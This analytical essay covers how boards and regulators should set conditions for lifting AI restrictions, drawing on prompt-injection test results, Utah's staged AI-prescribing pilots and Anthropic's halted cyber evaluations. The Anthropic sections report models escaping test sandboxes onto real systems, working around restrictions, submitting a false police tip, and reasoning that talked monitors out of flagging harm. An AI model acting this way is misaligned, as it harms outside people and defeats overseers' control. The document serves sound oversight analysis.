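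Anthropic hired the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack Opus 5 in "auto mode", its strongest set of safeguards, and none of the attacks succeeded in 72 scenarios with ten tries each. More worryingly, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the pseudonymous researcher wunderwuzzi (2026), describes a later attack designed for the same model and safeguards in Anthropic's coding agent, which worked in 60% to 80% of a small number of tries. The zero in the browser row of the table also comes from auto mode. The attack on the coding agent doesn't disprove that result, but it shows that a score of zero can be a poor guide to attacks the testers didn't think of.

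The other result comes from PromptArmor, which sells security reviews of AI products. Its *FrontierBreach* tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

The central defect remains, but attacks on the best browser agents succeed much less often in tests than they did when Gartner gave its advice in December 2025. Waiting made sense then, but the lower success rate is a good reason to reconsider a block now, at least for tasks where a successful attack would do little harm. It is still reasonable to block an agent that can reach payroll or unpublished results, because a single successful attack could cause serious damage.

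Gartner does not appear to have revised its advice, although some of its research is available only to clients. Its 2026 guide to secure enterprise browsers describes a shift towards security features made for AI, according to Google, which offers the guide free and appears in it as a vendor. A company that blocked AI browsers on Gartner's advice may wait a long time for that advice to change, so it needs its own condition for lifting the block.

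### What a lifting condition should contain

A usable condition for lifting a block on AI browsers specifies a measured property, a threshold, a tester and an expiry date. "Until the risks are manageable" is too vague, because two reasonable people could look at the same results and disagree about whether a product had met it.

A company should choose a measure that matches its reason for the block. If it fears prompt injection, it should measure how often attacks succeed against the agent in its own set-up, on the work staff will give it. A general safety score isn't enough, as the difference between screen and coding results shows. Other fears need other measures, such as the share of bookings the agent gets wrong.

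**The threshold** should come from the board's risk appetite. Suppose purchasing staff want to use a browser agent to order supplies, and the company estimates that their agents would meet 1,000 malicious pages a year. A spending limit caps the loss from each successful attack at $500, and the agent can't reach confidential data. If the board accepts losses of $5,000 a year, it can accept ten successful attacks, or 1% of the pages. Fable 5.1 without safeguards would exceed that threshold, with an attack success rate of 2.64%.

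It had no failures with safeguards, but 110 scenarios are too few to show that it meets the threshold. The true failure rate could still be as high as 2.7%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. The ten tries in each scenario add little evidence, because a scenario that resists one try will often resist the next nine. The company would need about 300 different scenarios without a successful attack to support a rate of 1%. If it can't run that many, it can lower the spending limit and accept a higher rate.

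The tester should gain nothing from approval, but hiring an outside firm isn't enough, since Trajectory Labs was also an outside firm. The tester also needs the freedom and time to invent attacks against this set-up, and the company should ask to see how the attacks were chosen.

**The expiry date** matters because a test result can go out of date even if the product stays the same. In July, an attacker with 15 tries had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test. By September, after the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. New models can also be worse than old ones. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concluded that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. Anthropic has released Fable 5.2 since the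 September tests, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists new prompt injection results from its system card.

The model named in a product may not be the one that handles every request. As with Fable 5, Anthropic's filters pass some of Fable 5.1's requests to older models, and 21 of the 29 successful browser attacks succeeded against those older models. A company that approves an agent should find out which models can answer in place of the named one, and test them too.

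For the purchasing agent, the whole condition might read:

*Purchasing staff may use the browser agent on approved supplier sites, with a $500 limit on losses, once an independent tester has tried at least 300 different attack scenarios against our set-up and none has succeeded. The permission ends after six months, or earlier if the vendor changes the model, any fallback model or the safeguards. The agent stays off until it passes again.*

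## Utah's staged permission for an AI that prescribes medicine

One way to gather evidence for relaxing a rule is to test an agent before launch, as with the 300 attack scenarios for the purchasing agent. Another is to have a person check everything the agent does on the job, and to reduce the checks as its record grows. The US state of Utah has done this with AI systems that prescribe medicine, a job that normally requires a state licence. In its newest pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions to patients who have not seen a doctor.

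### The acne pilot

Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer questions about their health and family history, and upload photos of their face in different lighting. The AI analyses the photos and recommends a treatment. Patients then check in every week, and Nolla refers those who aren't improving to one of its clinicians.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision after the AI has issued the prescription. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as covering about the next 500 patients, so it would end at around the 600th.

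These stages would be reckless for many medicines, but they are tolerable here because the AI treats only mild to moderate acne and chooses from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Anything else goes to a clinician. A poorly chosen treatment may irritate the skin or do nothing, but the patient can usually stop using it before it does lasting harm, so it is reasonable for a doctor to review some prescriptions a little late.

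*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), the state's contract with Nolla, fixes these limits for 12 months. Nolla may offer only the services in its approved plan, and all parties must sign a written approval before the plan can change. Nolla is exploring adding birth control, which would need this approval. The contract relieves Nolla of certain rules but does not endorse its product.

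### The earlier pilot for renewals

Utah's first pilot of this kind, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks this against pharmacy records in the Surescripts network and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, requires physicians to review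 every decision for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the pharmacy receives it. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported renewal in 97% of cases. The AI passed the other 28% of requests to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them.

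The 91% is more informative than the 97% because only disagreements got a second reading, which could raise the figure but not lower it. A second physician reading some of the agreed cases might have found mistakes the first had missed. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

The disagreements did not necessarily lead to harm. After about three months, a status report on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements as carrying between no risk and "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about performance and had no robust evidence of benefits.

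Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first stage. Utah requires Doctronic to demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the second stage, but the agreement only lists what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI. It sets no minimum score, so it doesn't establish whether a 91% rate is enough.

### What a clean record proves

If the AI makes no serious error with its first 100 patients, we can estimate how high its error rate could still plausibly be. This calculation is an illustration, not Utah's stated reasoning for its stages. It also explains the rule of thumb from the OpenClaw and browser examples, which divides three by the number of trials.

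Let *p* be the probability of a serious error in any one case, and assume that it is the same in every case and that the cases are independent. The chance that one case goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* cases in a row go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true error rate were higher than this, a record with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time.

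| Cases with no serious error | Where the count comes from | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Acne, end of first stage | 3% |
| 250 | Renewals, end of first stage | 1.2% |
| 500 | Acne, end of second stage | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | Renewals, end of second stage | 0.24% |

The first 100 cases give only limited evidence that the AI is safe. An AI that makes a serious error in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without one, and less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. A single serious error among the first 100 raises the upper limit on its rate of serious errors from 3% to about 4.7%.

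A company can use the same calculation to choose the size of the next stage. After 100 clean cases, the error rate could still be 3%, so about 12 of the next 400 patients might receive a seriously wrong prescription before a doctor looked at it. In the renewal pilot, the upper limit of 1.2% also gives 12 errors among the next 1,000 patients. The figures match because the second stage in both pilots is four times as large as the first. But 12 serious errors with blood thinners would be much worse than 12 with acne cream. A company board that could tolerate only three such errors should make the second stage no larger than the first.

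Nolla also tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before launch, according to its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul. If these cases had been just like live ones and the system had made no serious error on them, the limit would already be 0.03%, and another 100 patients would barely lower it. The live stages are useful because test cases may differ from real patients in ways the company didn't expect.

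### Where the calculation fails

The calculation counts only the errors that reviewers notice. Doctronic's physician reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they might not notice the omission. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a full medical record can show a recent pregnancy or new kidney disease, which pharmacy records don't reliably reveal. If reviewers notice only half of all serious errors, 100 cases in which they found none support a limit of 6%, not 3%. A company can estimate the share its reviewers notice by adding cases with known errors to their queue and counting how many they catch.

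Early patients may also differ from later ones. According to the memo, there is an unknown self-selection bias among users of the renewal service. The first people to try an AI prescriber may be younger, healthier or better at describing their symptoms. Fadul hopes eventually to treat acne patients from the age of 13, and a clean record with adults would be weak evidence about teenagers. The same problem can arise within the first 100 patients. If only ten of them have dark skin, a clean record leaves an upper limit of about 26% on the rate of problems in that group. Repeat customers also weaken the evidence, because 500 prescriptions for 200 people are not 500 independent cases. Utah partly avoids this by counting patients instead of prescriptions.

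**Updates** can make the earlier record irrelevant. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found some of its escalations too cautious. That might help patients, but it would also make the system different from the one already tested. If a company changes its model after the 60th of 100 patients, only 40 cases test the new version, and the limit is about 7%. Doctronic's plan provides for continuous improvement but doesn't restart the patient count after an update. The state's policy office, however, welcomed overcaution in a new system and said "we aren't rushing" to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

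The error rate does not stay fixed under attack, because attackers look for cases in which the system fails and then repeat them. Data from honest patients is therefore little help in predicting what happens when someone uploads a forged label. Outside testers found potential vulnerabilities in Doctronic's system under this kind of use. The policy office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users, and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. This is a reasonable answer for a list of drugs with little resale value, but it would not be enough for the invoice agent, because an attacker makes money each time they trick it.

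### Objections from physicians

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep getting refills without that decision may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

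The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that other medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. They invited the licensing board to review the data with them.

The first of these replies is a good reason not to suspend the first stage, but it doesn't settle whether the later stages will be safe. The memo of 6 May makes a better case by arguing that busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills from pharmacy records alone. The AI should therefore be compared with ordinary practice, not with a careful appointment. But the memo also concedes the physicians' main point, that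 missing records matter most in long-term illness.

The office then proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also proposed screening questions before each refill of three drugs that reduce clotting, with a physician taking over if any answer suggested a problem. Patients on these drugs would need current laboratory results on file. This suggests that the original list was too broad, since it was meant to exclude drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The office did not propose requiring access to a full medical record, because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Instead, Doctronic would recommend that patients link their records or book a free video appointment, and would record why any patient declined both. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, later listed one drug as removed.

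The board didn't get the suspension it wanted, but its complaint about being left out seems to have worked. The state set up a joint working group with the board, and the policy office's director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that board members had helped develop the acne pilot.

A harder objection concerns responsibility. John Whyte, who leads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that "physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions". The Doctronic agreement moves away from that principle. A physician's name still appears on each renewal, but the state promises not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber when they rely on the AI. That leaves the company to hold responsible, but its terms of service said it could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the malpractice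 clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Nolla's later agreement forbids such disclaimers from the start. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, explained in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have yet to decide how liability works in these cases.

Mello thinks the renewal pilot "deserves thoughtful analysis", but she warns of scope creep, in which approving one narrow use soon leads to much wider use. Utah has since approved a third company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines, and the state's slides mention about 40 new proposals. One protection against scope creep is that Nolla's acne pilot began with its own first stage and could not rely on Doctronic's record. Skill at renewals is little evidence that an AI can diagnose a rash.

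### What a company board could copy

The most useful part of Utah's method is tying each reduction in oversight to a number of cases. If reductions depended only on dates, an agent could get less oversight after three months in which it did almost nothing. The published design of Samsung's 2026 trial did not link results to the next level of access. Utah's narrow scope matters as much, because it limits what can go wrong while there is still little evidence.

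The invoice agent could start with bills under $500 from existing suppliers. A clerk would approve each of the first 100 payments before it was made. Utah's next stage reviews decisions afterwards, but payments are hard to reverse, so the agent could schedule each of the next 400 for the following day to give a clerk time to cancel it. After that, clerks would check a random sample every week.

The company should add the pass mark that Doctronic's agreement lacks. For example, one serious error or a change of model could send the agent back to the first stage. The board would also need to define "serious error" before the pilot starts, since people may later be tempted to call an awkward case minor.

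Reviewers should check a smaller share of cases over time but never stop, and rare problems take longer to find in a small sample. Suppose an update raises the rate of serious errors to 1% in a service that handles 1,000 cases a month, and reviewers check 5% of them. Their sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the month's ten errors. On average, reviewers would take about two and a half months to find the first error, and the service would have made about 25 by then. A company should therefore check many more cases for a few weeks after any update.

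Unlike a company, Utah can waive the state's licensing rules, but it cannot waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the renewal pilot also depends on the US Food and Drug Administration, which has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. A hospital that wanted to use such a service would still have to judge whether it was safe enough, because the state's permission is explicitly not an endorsement.

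Utah relies on monthly reports from companies that want to expand, whereas a company can read its own agent's logs every day. But Utah has no stake in the product's success, while a company's board may have promised savings from it. The state also publishes its agreements and its critics' letters, so outsiders can find weaknesses such as the missing pass mark. A company could get some of the same benefit by having internal audit decide when the agent moves to the next stage.

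Finally, Doctronic's patients know they are dealing with an AI, consent to take part and can ask for a physician at any point. The suppliers and customers who would suffer from a company agent's mistakes often don't know the agent exists. The company can at least tell them about it and name a person who can correct its errors.

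## Anthropic's halted and restarted cyber evaluations

In July 2026, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it began looking for a problem in them. These evaluations test how well a model can attack computer systems, and Anthropic runs them before a release to design suitable safeguards. Utah's agreements set out in advance how oversight of its AI prescribers would loosen, but Anthropic had published no such schedule for restarting its evaluations. It had restarted them by the end of August. In October it separately withdrew live internet access from all its internal evaluations. Few companies run cyber evaluations, but any company that halts an agent after an incident has to decide what must change before the agent runs again.

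### A halt within a day

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all cyber evaluations on the day it found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, which it published on 30 July after reviewing 141,006 runs.

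In each incident, a Claude model running without its usual cyber safeguards was attempting a simulated hacking exercise that was meant to be offline. The exercise was connected to the internet by mistake, and the model gained unauthorised access to real systems outside the exercise.

Irregular, the security testing firm that also assessed GPT-6 Astra, had built the exercises. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the connection, and neither knew it was open. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either. The earliest incident was in April, so the problem went unnoticed for about three months until a competitor's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look.

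One reason is that Anthropic watched only some high-risk evaluations live and usually reviewed just a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1% sample would have had a 6% chance. To catch something this rare and serious, a company needs an alarm on every run.

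The table shows how the halt, the restart and the October suspension fit together.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Runs in which Claude may have reached the internet | Stopped all cyber evaluations |
| 30 July | Three incidents | Disclosed them |
| 4 August | The UK's AISI reported similar behaviour in its own tests | Began a separate analysis |
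| August | A set of runs that the first review had missed | Scanned them and found a fourth incident, from January |
| 31 August | | Announced that cyber evaluations had resumed under new conditions |
| 9 September | No other incident as severe in about 481 million transcripts | Disclosed the fourth incident and revised its view of the causes |
| 9 October | Four kinds of unintended action during evaluations and internal use | Suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations |

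Unlike the July decision, the October one covered every kind of internal evaluation, including those unrelated to hacking, but let them continue offline.

### What had to be in place before the restart

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced the restart and its terms on 31 August. Some of the terms concern reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Anthropic had also paused the riskier parts of this training.

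| Activity | Status on 31 August | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own cyber evaluations | Running | Live monitoring, stronger isolation for high-risk sandboxes, and a check of recent transcripts |
| Cyber evaluations by outside partners | Running | Each partner commits to a set of practices |
| Outside cyber evaluations that need the internet | Case by case | Anthropic and the partner consider whether they can reliably stop a run that exceeds its scope |
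| Most reinforcement learning | Running | Live monitoring in the riskier training environments |
| Some high-risk training environments | Paused | A person reviews them, or Anthropic installs an updated monitor |

The live monitor is a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspicious. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Before July, Anthropic relied largely on how the environment was configured, so a single mistake was enough to cause an incident.

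In its check of recent transcripts, Anthropic found no case in which a model had broken out of its own sandbox to reach outside systems. It did find configuration mistakes that models had made use of, though none led to harm outside the sandbox. Anthropic was still fixing the mistakes when it announced the restart.

Outside partners had to do more than close the connection. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt these practices:

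- Run the model in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify the configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, offline and under close supervision.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't finish a task as intended often looks for another way.
- State in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions.
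- Monitor each run and end it if the model goes outside those limits.

The advice on phrasing comes from the July incidents. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. This was false, and it may have led them to doubt that the systems they reached were real. The instruction "You should not access the internet" remains clear even if someone has left a connection open.

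These rules are sensible, but Anthropic asked partners only to commit to them, and its announcement describes no audits or penalties. It also does not specify whether Anthropic or the partner verifies the configuration, which is a serious gap because the original failure was a misunderstanding between the two.

The exception for internet access has a similar weakness. It is right to ask, before granting one, whether anyone can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its scope. But Anthropic does not say who has the authority to approve an exception, what detection rate counts as reliable, or when an exception expires. It is also unclear who has the final say if Anthropic and a partner disagree.

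A company that has halted its invoice agent could set more specific conditions for restarting it. Its policy might allow only the head of security to reconnect the agent to the bank, for 30 days at a time, and only after the monitor has stopped all 300 forged payments in a test. That result would support a miss rate of no more than 1%, by the calculation used for Utah's pilots.

### The spring freeze

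Anthropic had slowed its work for safety reasons earlier in the year. Training environments, which set and score the tasks used in reinforcement learning, sometimes have flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It had also found that some training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

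In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that runs them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks. Each one had to be fixed and re-certified before it could return to training.

Over roughly the same period Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic hasn't published the criteria, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were.

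The freeze required a new decision on each faulty environment, much as a company might re-authorise its agents one by one after a security failure. In the August restart, Anthropic instead permitted cyber evaluations in general, provided that each one followed the new practices. This is quicker, but it depends on somebody checking that each evaluation complies.

The spring reassignments also came with exit criteria, but Anthropic's 30 July disclosure gave none for resuming cyber evaluations. Anthropic published the conditions only when it announced that the evaluations had resumed. A company that waits until the end to write its conditions can easily settle on ones it has already met. A full list is too much to expect on the day of an emergency halt, but the company would do better to write one within the first week, before it knows which repairs will be difficult.

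The spring measures had their own failures. Human reviewers dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. Anthropic also admits that the security work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", which is where the incidents took place.

### Was the August restart premature?

The case for restarting is that the conditions dealt with the known cause of the incidents disclosed in July, all of which depended on an open internet connection. The new practices closed that connection by default, required a check before each evaluation and added an alarm in case the check failed. In a longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic reported that its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. This result is encouraging, but Anthropic published it after the restart, and the test used incidents the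 company already knew about.

A longer halt would also have had drawbacks, because a developer that can't run cyber evaluations has to delay its models or release them knowing less about what they can do.

The extra layers could reduce harm even if nobody knows why the model misbehaves. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 evaluations, a mistake leaves 100 of them connected to the internet, and the model would cause harm in 30 of those if nothing stopped it. With a monitor that stops 95% of harmful actions, the expected number of harmful cases falls to 1.5. If a check before each evaluation also catches nine out of ten open connections, it falls to about 0.15.

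The argument against restarting is that Anthropic did so before it understood the models' part in the incidents. On 30 July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. By 31 August it was describing two alignment problems, though its investigation was unfinished. These were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

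In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Mythos 5 had repeatedly said that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic looked for the origin of this behaviour in the model's training and found no single root cause.

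In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the exercise to have no permitted solution, which makes bad behaviour more likely than in a normal test. Even so, 30% is far too high to rely on the model's restraint.

Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake. The live monitors did catch the incident. A company that uses one AI model to check another should therefore test whether the checker still works when the first model gives a plausible excuse.

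### What the fourth incident changes

The fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened in an exercise from the same partner, with the same mistaken internet connection, so the August conditions would have addressed it too. But it shows that the first search was incomplete. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to choose which transcripts to examine, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access.

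Anthropic found those runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In its announcement of 31 August, Anthropic still referred to three incidents from its own review and didn't mention the gap. It may not have finished examining the fourth case by then. But a board deciding whether to restart the evaluations would want to know that the list of incidents could be incomplete, even if the details had to come later.

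In a second, much wider search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this flagged. The search found the four known incidents again, including one that a different monitor had missed, and no others of similar or worse severity. This is some evidence that the search worked, but it doesn't show how many cases of an unfamiliar kind both stages would miss.

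The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the weak point is the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner built all four exercises. That explains how the models reached the internet in these cases, but not what happened at AISI, which had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests.

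Anthropic knew about the AISI tests almost four weeks before it announced the restart. Those tests had already shown that closing accidental connections would not be enough when an evaluation needs a real connection. The restart therefore seems defensible for evaluations in sealed environments. The evidence for restarting evaluations with live internet access was much weaker, because their main protections were the model's own judgement and a monitor that Anthropic had only just built.

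### The October cases and their dates

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting round limits on data access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It called the real-world impact minimal and considered the cases much less severe than the earlier incidents.

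The four unintended behaviors matter for the restart because they occurred during such ordinary work. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, lists the tasks as web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection. In most cases Claude couldn't finish the task as instructed and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic had warned in August that cyber evaluations were unusually likely to produce this sort of persistence, and had written its practices for partners with those evaluations in mind.

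At least one of the cases predated the August measures. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) mentions an invented tip to the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted it in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

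The review behind the restart was too narrow to find that case. Anthropic had searched recent evaluations of unreleased models for sandbox escapes and configuration mistakes, but Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, and a model can submit a form on a website without escaping a sandbox. The case isn't evidence that the August measures failed, because it happened before they existed.

We can't place the other cases before or after 31 August with the same confidence. An earlier case would mean that Anthropic had been slow to find a problem, while a later one would mean that a model had got past the new safeguards or worked somewhere they didn't apply. When a company reports incidents after a restart, it should give the date each one happened as well as the date it found out.

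The October cases suggest that the August decision's narrow scope was a bigger problem than its timing. Waiting another month to restart sealed cyber evaluations would not have stopped a model from filling in the wrong form during an ordinary web task, but reviewing every evaluation with live internet access, whatever its subject, might have.

It is less clear what would end the October suspension. According to the Korean summary, it will last until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. According to the headline of Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), it will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic could satisfy the first condition with a checklist, but it might never satisfy the second. Like Gartner's advice on AI browsers, neither condition includes a measurement or a pass mark.

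The suspension also can't solve the whole problem. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But customers give agents vague tasks on the live internet every day, and a developer that never tests its models there will learn about the models' mistakes from customers. Anthropic will eventually have to restore internet access for some tests, perhaps starting with websites it runs itself.

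### OpenAI's automatic pause

OpenAI had to make similar decisions after its models reached Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. A fixed period is easy to announce and check, but it may not match how long the repairs take. Anthropic's pause on its riskier training lasted several weeks, and parts of the pause continued until particular environments had passed a review.

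OpenAI also reportedly has a rule that an unresolved alert triggers an automatic pause. Anthropic's classifier already ends a suspicious run by itself, but the company's announcement doesn't mention any point at which unanswered alerts would stop the rest of the work. On 23 July, people at Anthropic had to decide to halt everything. They did so quickly, but another team might hesitate if a product launch were a few days away. With an automatic pause, anyone who wants to continue has to resolve the alert first.

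How well the rule works depends on what counts as "resolved". If a reviewer can close an alert by marking it as a false alarm, work continues even when the reviewer is wrong. Anthropic's reviewers made that mistake with training environments in the spring. An automatic pause helps when people ignore alerts, but does little when they dismiss them too easily. A company could require a second person to agree before anyone closes a serious alert.

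Whether such a rule is practical also depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms. Suppose a company's agents complete 2,000 tasks a day and each alert takes an hour to investigate. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of tasks, one person can handle the two false alarms a day. If it wrongly flags 1%, there are 20 a day, and the company needs about three full-time people to prevent constant pauses. The company can limit the disruption by pausing only the class of agents that raised the alert, unless the fault is in something all the agents share.

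### METR's independent review

Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents yet.

METR has published other work on Anthropic that is easy to confuse with this investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of a report that Anthropic issues regularly under its company-wide safety policy. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not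 change its conclusions.

METR's access has improved since it took on that review. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported on a new arrangement in October for safety reviews inside the company. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot veto METR's reports under this arrangement but can require narrow redactions. An evaluator with access to a company's systems is much more likely to find a missing set of transcripts than one that must rely on the company's summary.

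The investigation proved useful before METR reported anything, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing the transcripts. But almost all of the explanation for the four incidents still comes from Anthropic, which also decided when it was safe to restart.

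## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

When Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations in July 2026, it published the conditions for restarting them only after they had resumed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, by contrast, was an attempt to decide years ahead which safeguards a more capable model would need. The policy governs how Anthropic develops and releases its own models, and it covers only catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. Anthropic has revised it eight times since September 2023. In February 2026 it dropped the policy's best-known promise, to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. In November it announced that it had met a threshold that could have forced a pause under the earlier rules.

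### The original if-then design

The first version consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the safeguards of a stricter AI Safety Level (ASL) in place. When announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave the example of a model with enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a weapon. Such a model would need stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

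A company could write the same kind of rule for its invoice agent: if the agent is to pay bills above $5,000, then the telephone check on new bank details must already be working. That way, the company decides what is safe before anyone is impatient for the higher limit.

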